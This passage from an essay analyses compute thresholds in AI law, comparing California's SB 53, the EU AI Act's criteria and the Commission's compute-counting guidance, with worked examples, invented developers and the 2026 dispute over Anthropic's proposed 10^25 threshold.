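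A small firm with a dangerous model is a harder problem for them. They accept that an entity trigger may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer for those models. They maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. That is a good reply if the law is meant to gather evidence about new risks, the main purpose they give it, but much weaker if it is meant to prevent an attack, because an attacker can use whichever capable model has the worst safeguards. California may close part of this gap. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces a recommendation for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.

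Rich companies that only adapt other developers' models raise the opposite problem. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) discusses Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. SB 53 seems to count the compute used to train the base model towards the total for the adapted model. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, and its revenue would put it in the upper tier. Alibaba had not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could calculate the total. But if the base model's compute does not count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build near-frontier products on open-weight models with little oversight.

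Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This is consistent with the statute, under which the department is to fit the term to developers "who are themselves at the frontier", though only the legislature can change the definition. Curl's limit is in effect an entity test, which could be quantified with a threshold for research spending. Research spending would suit this case better than revenue, because a travel company can earn billions while spending little on AI research.

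Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider mixed triggers. A law could cover any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and regulate the whole company, including its security and governance. It could also require both a large model and high spending, which would spare more companies that pose little risk, or accept either, which would miss fewer dangerous ones.

### The EU's list of criteria

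The EU AI Act has the longest official list of quantities, in its Annex XIII. The Commission must take them into account when it considers designating a model as having systemic risk:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or an estimate based on the cost, time or energy used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
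- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and what tools it has access to
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The list mixes early figures with late ones and gives them no weights, whereas international bank regulators combine several indicators into a weighted score. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. This makes the result hard for a provider to predict, especially as one criterion may decide it. The Commission's guidance on AI agents notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

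Only the criterion about market impact has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This threshold is based on availability, so a provider might reach it even if few of those businesses use the model much. Meeting this one criterion does not by itself put the model in the systemic-risk category.

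It is unclear whether user numbers alone could justify designation. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider of a popular chatbot without such capabilities could argue that its risks fall outside the definition. Röttger and colleagues think the Act allows the Commission to consider reach, and they propose it as one of several criteria. Under their scheme, providers above certain thresholds would report monthly user counts to the authority. These reports would give the Commission data on end-users, for whom the Annex sets no threshold.

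### Five developers under three rules

Applying three rules to five invented developers shows how much the choice of quantity matters. The compute rule covers a developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the training of any base model. The entity rule covers a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. The combined rule uses compute as a filter. Any model above 10^25 operations must be tested for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the rule covers the developer if the model scores at least 60 out of 100 or has more than 50 million users.

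Alder is a large laboratory. Birch is a well-funded laboratory that has not released anything. Cedar is a small firm that trained its model on outputs from Alder's model. Dogwood is a travel company that fine-tuned another company's open-weight model. Elm trains its own models inefficiently.

| Developer | Compute | Revenue | AI research spending | Users | Test score | Compute rule | Entity rule | Combined rule |
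|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | $12 billion | $9 billion | 300 million | 82 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2.5 billion | None | 85 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cedar | 6 × 10^24 | $30 million | $60 million | 2 million | 74 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dogwood | 1.5 × 10^26 | $11 billion | $80 million | 60 million | 45 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
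| Elm | 1.2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $400 million | 500,000 | 35 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

If the law exists to prevent cyberattacks and the test is accurate, the law should cover Alder, Birch and Cedar. All three rules cover Alder and Birch but miss Cedar. The compute rule also covers Dogwood and Elm, whose models are not dangerous in this way. The entity rule correctly excludes those two, but its good result depends partly on Birch's budget. If Birch had spent $900 million, the entity rule would have missed the model with the highest score.

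The combined rule covers Dogwood because of its users, which is a mistake in a law about cyberattacks but not in one about the influence of chatbots on public opinion. Developers also find out later whether the combined rule covers them. Alder and Birch can work out before training that the first two rules cover them, but under the combined rule they know only that they will have to take a test. Dogwood could come under the law by gaining customers, without changing its model.

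If SB 53's revenue test were added to the compute rule, Alder and Dogwood would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk because their revenue exceeds $500 million. Birch would not have to because it has no revenue.

Lowering the filter to 5 × 10^24 operations would bring in Cedar but would also mean testing many more developers. Another option is to change whose operations count. Curl suggests that regulators may need to include the compute of the "teacher" model when a smaller model learns from its outputs. Adding Alder's 4 × 10^26 operations to Cedar's total would put Cedar far above both compute thresholds. Dogwood would fall below both if only its own fine-tuning counted.

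## Counting training compute

Whether a compute rule covers Cedar and Dogwood depends on whose operations go into the total, which SB 53 settles only in part. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, go further, with an annex on how developers should estimate training compute and what they may leave out. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

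### Two ways to estimate the total

The annex offers an architecture-based method, which starts from the model's design. It gives a formula for large dense transformers, which are language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token counts again each time the developer reuses it. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

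For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose the developer of the same model used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 69 days, or about 5.96 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. The Commission's figure for the H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Multiplying the four numbers again gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

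That is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than half of California's. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the first formula's operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed. The second method then returns the first one's answer. "Utilisation" can also mean the share of time a chip is busy, and the annex does not define the term. A chip can be busy 95 percent of the time and still reach only 40 percent of its peak speed. A developer that used 95 percent in the second method would get 9.0 × 10^25 operations.

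The architecture formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. This computation, as a share of the formula's total, is at most roughly the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent one token). With a width of 16,000, the omission is about 4 percent for passages of 8,000 tokens but 67 percent for passages of 128,000. A footnote in the annex is meant to restrict the formula to models for which the omission is negligible, but it compares passage length with the number of parameters, not with the width, so practically any language model qualifies.

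Developers may use any method they judge to be accurate within 30 percent of the figure they report. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the EU threshold. Adding 30 percent to the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model gives only 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. SB 53 has no error margin.

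### What belongs in the total

Before using the formulas to calculate a training run's compute, someone has to decide what the run includes. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. SB 53 only lists the stages of training to include.

| Item | The Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
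| Failed runs | Leave out failed experiments that only taught the staff something; no express rule on a failed main run | No rule |
| Synthetic data | Count the work of generating it, including discarded data, unless the data is public | No rule |
| Distillation | Leave out the training of the teacher model | No rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Count updates to the model; leave out the training of separate reward models; no express rule on the model's practice attempts | Included, but no rule on which operations count |
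| Merged models | Count the training of all the models that went into the merger | No express rule |
| Mixture-of-experts models | No special formula | No rule |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count; no weighting |

Several of these choices can move a model across a threshold. Synthetic data is text or other training material generated by a model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the parameters aren't being adjusted. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens, and keeps the best trillion as part of its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating the 10 trillion tokens takes 8.1 × 10^24 operations, all of which count, because the developer needed the rejected text to select the rest. The total rises to 1.44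 × 10^25, so the EU presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

If the same trillion tokens were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate them and keep its total at 6.3 × 10^24. The Commission allows this because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. But two identical models can then have different totals.

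The larger model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and none of those count towards the smaller one. Cedar would therefore stay far below the EU threshold, even though it learned from Alder's model. Curl suggests that California count the teacher's compute, which would reverse this. Curl accepts that doing so would blur the line between models, and that developers who build on someone else's model may be unable to find out how much compute that model took. Under the Commission's approach, developers can mostly work out the total from their own records, but it leaves out much of the compute behind the student's abilities. SB 53 probably leaves out the teacher's compute too, because a student model that starts from fresh weights is not a modification of "a preceding foundation model".

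Reinforcement learning leaves a larger gap. The model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on some of them. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on 5 trillion of those. The training takes 2.1 × 10^24 operations and writing the attempts takes 2.8 × 10^24. The model's total is 8.4 × 10^24 if only the training counts, and 1.12 × 10^25 if writing the attempts counts too. The Commission's general rule and its treatment of discarded synthetic data both favour counting the attempts, but the annex does not mention them, so a developer could argue in good faith for either figure.

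Failed runs raise a similar problem. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from fresh weights, it keeps only what it learned from the first attempt, so under the general rule that attempt shouldn't count. But most failures are smaller. If a run crashes on day 60 and the developer restarts it from a copy saved on day 50, the architecture formula counts the tokens from those ten days once. Multiplying chips by time counts the ten days twice unless the developer subtracts the lost days. On a 69-day run, the difference is about 14 percent.

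A developer can also merge models by averaging their weights. If two models each took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model's total is 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold without any new training. Often the two are variants of one base model, in which case it seems right to count the base model's training once, because it happened once. The annex has no rule on this.

A mixture-of-experts model, which is a type of sparse model, might have 600 billion parameters, of which only 40 billion are active for any token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations using all the parameters and 3.6 × 10^24, fifteen times less, using only the active ones. The smaller figure is closer to the number of operations the chips would perform. The European Commission offers the formula only for dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters,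 so developers of mixture-of-experts models need the annex's more general version, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. An outsider who knew only the advertised size could easily put such a model in the wrong category.

Developers can also save time by training with less precise numbers, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit ones. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. The Commission counts every operation equally, so saving time this way doesn't reduce the total. A developer using the hardware method has to use the chip's higher 8-bit peak speed. If it measured utilisation against that peak but multiplied by the 16-bit one, it would report about half the true figure. The EU's presumption refers only to floating-point operations, while California's statute also counts integer operations. On a literal reading, a developer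 that switched to integer arithmetic could therefore lower its EU total but not its Californian one.

### The 10^23 criterion for "general-purpose"

The EU's systemic-risk threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The AI Act defines these by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it gives no test for either. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer has duties such as writing a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, even if the model's training compute is far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations.

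The count for this purpose is narrower than the one for systemic risk, so one model can have two official totals. The narrower count includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, and therefore excludes those used to generate synthetic data.

The Commission derived the 10^23 threshold from a recital in the Act, which describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Its staff estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. The threshold does not follow the recital closely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while another exceeds it with just 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens. An image model is so close to the threshold that its classification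 depends on the assumed chip utilisation. The Commission assumed 50 percent, which gives 1.1 × 10^23, but at 40 percent the figure would be 8.6 × 10^22.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech meets the criterion, since it generates text, yet it isn't general-purpose because it does one narrow job. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only sharpen images or only compose music. A chess or weather model doesn't meet the criterion if it generates none of the listed outputs. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose in the rare case that it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

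The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as calling the criterion fairly straightforward and easy for companies to assess. The compute threshold and the list of outputs are easy to assess, but the exceptions are harder because a developer that wants to use one still has to argue about "significant generality", the phrase the threshold was supposed to replace.

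The European Commission's draft had a lower threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission said it raised the threshold because its earlier examples included models that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained purely for research. It did not think those models were representative of the ones the Act should cover. It has also left open the use of benchmarks in future.

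The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be current. The European Commission's official web page for them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision in April 2026. A July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, since the second is exactly a year after the original and the firm describes the same 10^23 threshold. The Commission's AI Office has also answered questions about compute thresholds and fine-tuning in a separate document, but the summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* includes no new figures.

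### Modifying another developer's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model still counts as the same model after any changes its developer makes once the main training run has started. Further training adds to the model's total compute, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 operations can cross the EU threshold a year later.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or another 5.2 trillion tokens of training. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more operations for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

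A company that meets the test has to document only its own changes, unless the original model was in the systemic-risk category. In that case, the EU presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company takes on the systemic-risk duties.

If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's total and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model is in the systemic-risk category and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it isn't. The fixed thresholds can be much stricter than the main test. For example, a third of the 70-billion-parameter model's total is 2.1 × 10^24, more than sixty times the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 that would apply to it.

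SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third test. Curl's worry about Airbnb and Qwen depends on counting the original training run, but Airbnb could argue from the statute's wording that it isn't a frontier developer. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Alibaba, not Airbnb, used the computing power that went into Qwen. On this reading, Airbnb's adapted model could be a frontier model without Airbnb being a frontier developer. The state could reply that the definition refers back to a total that expressly includes the original run. A court or the legislature would have to settle the point.

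An earlier California bill, SB 1047, avoided this ambiguity. In the version that a State Assembly committee analysed, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

To compare these tests, suppose an open-weight model has 500 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A travel company like Airbnb fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of customer-service conversations, which takes 6 × 10^21 operations. A maker of coding tools like Cursor trains it on another 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25. The table shows whether each company would take on duties for the modified model, assuming the original is in the EU's systemic-risk category and would have been a covered model under SB 1047.

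| Test | Travel company | Coding company |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original total known: modification over 4 × 10^25 | No | No |
| EU, original total unknown: modification over 3.3 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| SB 53, if the original run counts: over 10^26 altogether | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, if only the company's own operations count: over 10^26 | No | No |
| SB 1047, version above: modification of at least 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

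Under either reading, SB 53 treats a company that lightly fine-tuned the model for customer service the same as one that increased its training compute by a quarter. Neither company meets the EU's main test, because the original model used so much training compute. The more compute the original developer used, the more another company can add before it becomes responsible for the modified model.

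The EU's fallback does separate the two companies, but it makes the coding company's duties depend on what the company can find out. The company has to take on the systemic-risk duties only if it can't estimate the original model's total training compute. It can read the parameter count from the published weights, so it lacks only the number of training tokens. If the original developer discloses that number, the coding company can estimate the total as six times the parameter count times the token count, and show that its own training used only a quarter as much compute.

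## Setting a compute threshold and keeping it current

A developer that has counted its operations compares the total with 10^25 in the EU and with 10^26 in California, New York or Illinois. Lawmakers chose powers of ten on either side of the largest models of 2023, so that the EU threshold would cover existing models and the state threshold would cover only future ones. They did not base either number on evidence that models become dangerous at that size.

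### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023 as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a better one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) puts that figure at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. No known model had reached it. The order targeted the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had yet seen, and its requirements were fairly light. Developers would have had to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.

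The department proposed reporting rules in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order four months later. By then, California's legislature had used the placeholder threshold in SB 1047, and three states have since put it into laws that impose heavier duties than the order did.

The EU's legislators set their threshold at 10^25, low enough to cover the best models already on the market, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This suits the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The British government took a similar approach without a numerical threshold for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its definition of "frontier AI" covered models that match or exceed the best existing ones, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

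The executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because specialised models can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of a chatbot's size. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers made it select for toxicity instead of against it, MegaSyn produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. Some were known biochemical agents, and others were new compounds that looked at least as deadly. Pistillo and colleagues concede that in some fields, dangerous models may need so little compute that no threshold would be a practical restriction.

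Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. That seems right about the exact numbers, but an arbitrary threshold does less damage if a developer that crosses it only faces closer scrutiny.

### The debate of 2024

The argument for counting operations starts from scaling laws, formulas in which a model's error in predicting unseen data falls smoothly as its training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

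Some researchers think such jumps are an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 95 percent, the share of questions it answers correctly rises from 11 to 60 percent, so a steady gain in accuracy looks like a sudden new ability. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a mathematical answer, for example, is either right or wrong. On either account, developers can't reliably predict what a much larger model will be able to do, which is a reason to examine one when it appears.

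Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they considered it an imperfect proxy for risk, so they recommended that regulators use it to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, then use the test results to help choose safeguards.

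When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, he asked whether regulation should be based on cost and computations or should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that thresholds are the best tool available for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Without a simple first filter, a regulator evaluating actual risks would have to ask every developer to assess its models, including university groups whose models are nowhere near dangerous.

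Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the most detailed case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Hooker called the thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion.

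This example is stronger evidence against using parameter counts than against using compute. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the 6PD formula, Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. The newer model, Llama, had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. Still, a fivefold saving in less than a year could make a threshold outdated if nobody revises it.

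Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that a threshold gives large developers another reason to use less compute, which start-ups, universities and Chinese companies already have reasons to do. This effect is probably weak far from the threshold, because compute is expensive and every developer wants to save it anyway. It matters for a company that could finish just above or just below the threshold.

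Hooker and the defenders of thresholds agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and that any threshold should change over time. They disagreed about whether a rough filter is better than none. The defenders argued only for a filter that leads to further assessment, which is close to how the EU uses its threshold. Their 2024 case offers little support for California's approach, which relies on the number alone, with no rebuttal or designation to correct it.

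### More models above the line, and strong ones below it

The first model known to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, sixteen months after the executive order. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Separately, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Kumar and Manning also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

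Similar growth has already happened at a lower level of compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that only two models had passed 10^23 operations by 2017, and over 200 had by the time they wrote. The Commission now uses 10^23, which once picked out the largest models in the world, as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose.

These counts overstate the burden somewhat, because most of the laws' duties apply to each company rather than each model. If twenty developers release ten models each, they have to write twenty safety frameworks for the 200 models. But the counts do show that training a model with more than 10^26 operations will soon no longer mean it is at the frontier.

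The forecasts don't cover capable models below the threshold, and the best evidence on those comes from a developer. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The company had earlier led people to expect larger training runs. In March 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, that it did not class Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 model and that training it had cost some tens of millions of dollars. It added that later models would be "much bigger".

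California meant SB 53 to track the most advanced systems, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that some of the most advanced systems of 2026 were not frontier models under the law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or meant to train, even one model above the compute threshold. But the law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a frontier model, so Anthropic could lawfully have released its models below the threshold without one.

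Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's statement about its own models, and whether a model falls below the threshold depends on what the company counted. A total that left out the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, for example, could put a model below the threshold when a fuller count would put it above. Most other developers have not published comparable figures. Still, the admission is consistent with what Hooker and others had predicted, and Anthropic had little to gain from making it if it wanted to look well regulated.

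### Three ways to need less training compute

Algorithmic progress is the most general cause. Better training methods, model designs and uses of data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If C₀ is the compute that a capability needs today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then the compute it needs after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations needs 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. That is below even the EU's threshold. Pistillo and colleagues report research that found a slower rate, with better algorithms equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the same capability needs one-sixteenth of the operations after three years, or about 6.3 × 10^24.

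| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 times (doubling every nine months) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

The nine-month estimate rests on models from before 2025, and researchers dispute how to measure the gains. Gundlach and colleagues did it by removing six known improvements from a model and seeing how much worse it got. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online forum debate about their results, objects that the field has produced more than forty such innovations. It lists several that the experiment left out but the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use, and it credits one newer training method, Muon, with roughly doubling efficiency alone. If the reply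 is right, experiments on a handful of older techniques will underestimate the rate. Legislatures face a problem even if this dispute remains unsettled, because at every rate in the table except the slowest, a threshold set today will be off by a factor of more than ten within three years.

Distillation works differently because it depends on an existing, stronger model. That is how Cedar, the small firm in the earlier example, got a dangerous model using 6 × 10^24 operations. Maldonado adds other ways of deriving a small model from a large one, such as pruning, which removes the less useful parameters. Distillation mostly helps developers who are behind catch up. Lowering the threshold would cover some distilled models, but it would also cover every unrelated model of the same size. A more precise rule would count the compute used to train the stronger model or explicitly cover distilled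 models, as New York's law originally did.

Developers and users can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason longer before it replies or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts, and the user can tell at once whether an attack has worked. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed.

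Other improvements after training have a similar effect. According to Pistillo and colleagues, many methods, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, can raise capabilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some can match more than a twentyfold increase. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 or more, though its official compute total would rise little or not at all. No change to a training threshold fixes this very well. A lower threshold would leave more room for such gains, but how much room a regulator needs depends on how much users are willing to spend.

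McCandlish's models may have benefited from all three. If they learned from a larger unreleased model, counting the compute used to train that model might put them above the 10^26 threshold. If Anthropic just trained them more efficiently, only a lower threshold or a different measure would cover them.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has changed its mind about thresholds more than once. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* floated a test based on the company alone, with annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Later that year, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it accepted 10^26 as a starting point and warned that some powerful models might escape it. The company's *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, combines the two approaches. It would cover a developer that meets both of these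 conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

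In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described it as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, said it covered too much.

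In a post on X, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks asked whether the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations still marks the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He raised the issue again on 30 November. The leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argued that small firms would bear costs that rich laboratories can easily absorb, which would help those laboratories compete.

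Cost is a good argument against using a threshold of 10^25 operations alone. At the earlier rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and compliance would cost it $5 million a year, an eighth of its revenue. Anthropic's second condition would exempt this company unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. If the company had $600 million in AI revenue, it would be covered, but the same $5 million would be less than 1 percent of its revenue.

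The stronger part of Sacks's objection is the word "eventually." As chips get cheaper, a run of 10^25 operations will become routine for any sizeable software company, and the first condition will exclude almost nobody. Only the second condition would then limit which companies the bill covers. Anthropic would adjust the dollar figures for inflation, but AI revenue is likely to grow much faster than prices, and "AI-derived revenue" could come to describe most of what a software company sells. Unless the yearly review raised the figures, the bill might then cover many companies that are large but far from the frontier.

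McCandlish's disclosure, days after Sacks's second statement, weakens the comparison with 10^27. Sacks may be right about the largest training runs, but the most capable models may have taken less compute to train. If some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, then 10^25 is less than a hundred times below them, and a threshold near 10^27 would miss them.

The two sides want the law to cover different things. If "frontier" means the front of the field, the threshold should rise as the largest models grow, and 10^25 is too low. But Anthropic's framework is meant to cover any model capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, even if it is behind the rest of the field. For that purpose, the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient. With efficiency tripling each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in October 2026 matches one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26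 when President Biden signed his order, so Anthropic's proposal would exempt more capable models than the original 10^26 threshold did.

That comparison does not prove that 10^25 is the right threshold. Nobody in 2023 knew that a 10^26 model would be dangerous, and experience with such models may show that officials were too worried, or that defences have improved enough to handle them. A developer whose models have shown nothing worrying in years of testing has a fair argument for a higher threshold.

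Both parties also have something to gain. Any of these rules would cover Anthropic, so a lower threshold would not add to its obligations and may burden its smaller competitors, in which Sacks's industry invests. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Sacks had argued for relying on product liability instead of an approval regime. Liability needs no compute threshold because courts look at the harm a product has already done, but for the same reason it gives regulators no warning. The two approaches can also coexist, as in the EU, where strict product-liability rules apply alongside the AI Act from 9 December 2026.

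Much of the conflict comes from using one threshold to trigger every obligation. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several thresholds with different consequences. They describe a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, under which developers of smaller models would only have to register and run benchmarks, while developers of larger models would need a safety plan and a permit. A start-up could accept a 10^25 threshold that required a two-page notice, but it would have much more reason to object if the same threshold required outside evaluators and risk reports twice a year, which are among the duties Anthropic proposes.

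### Ways of revising the number

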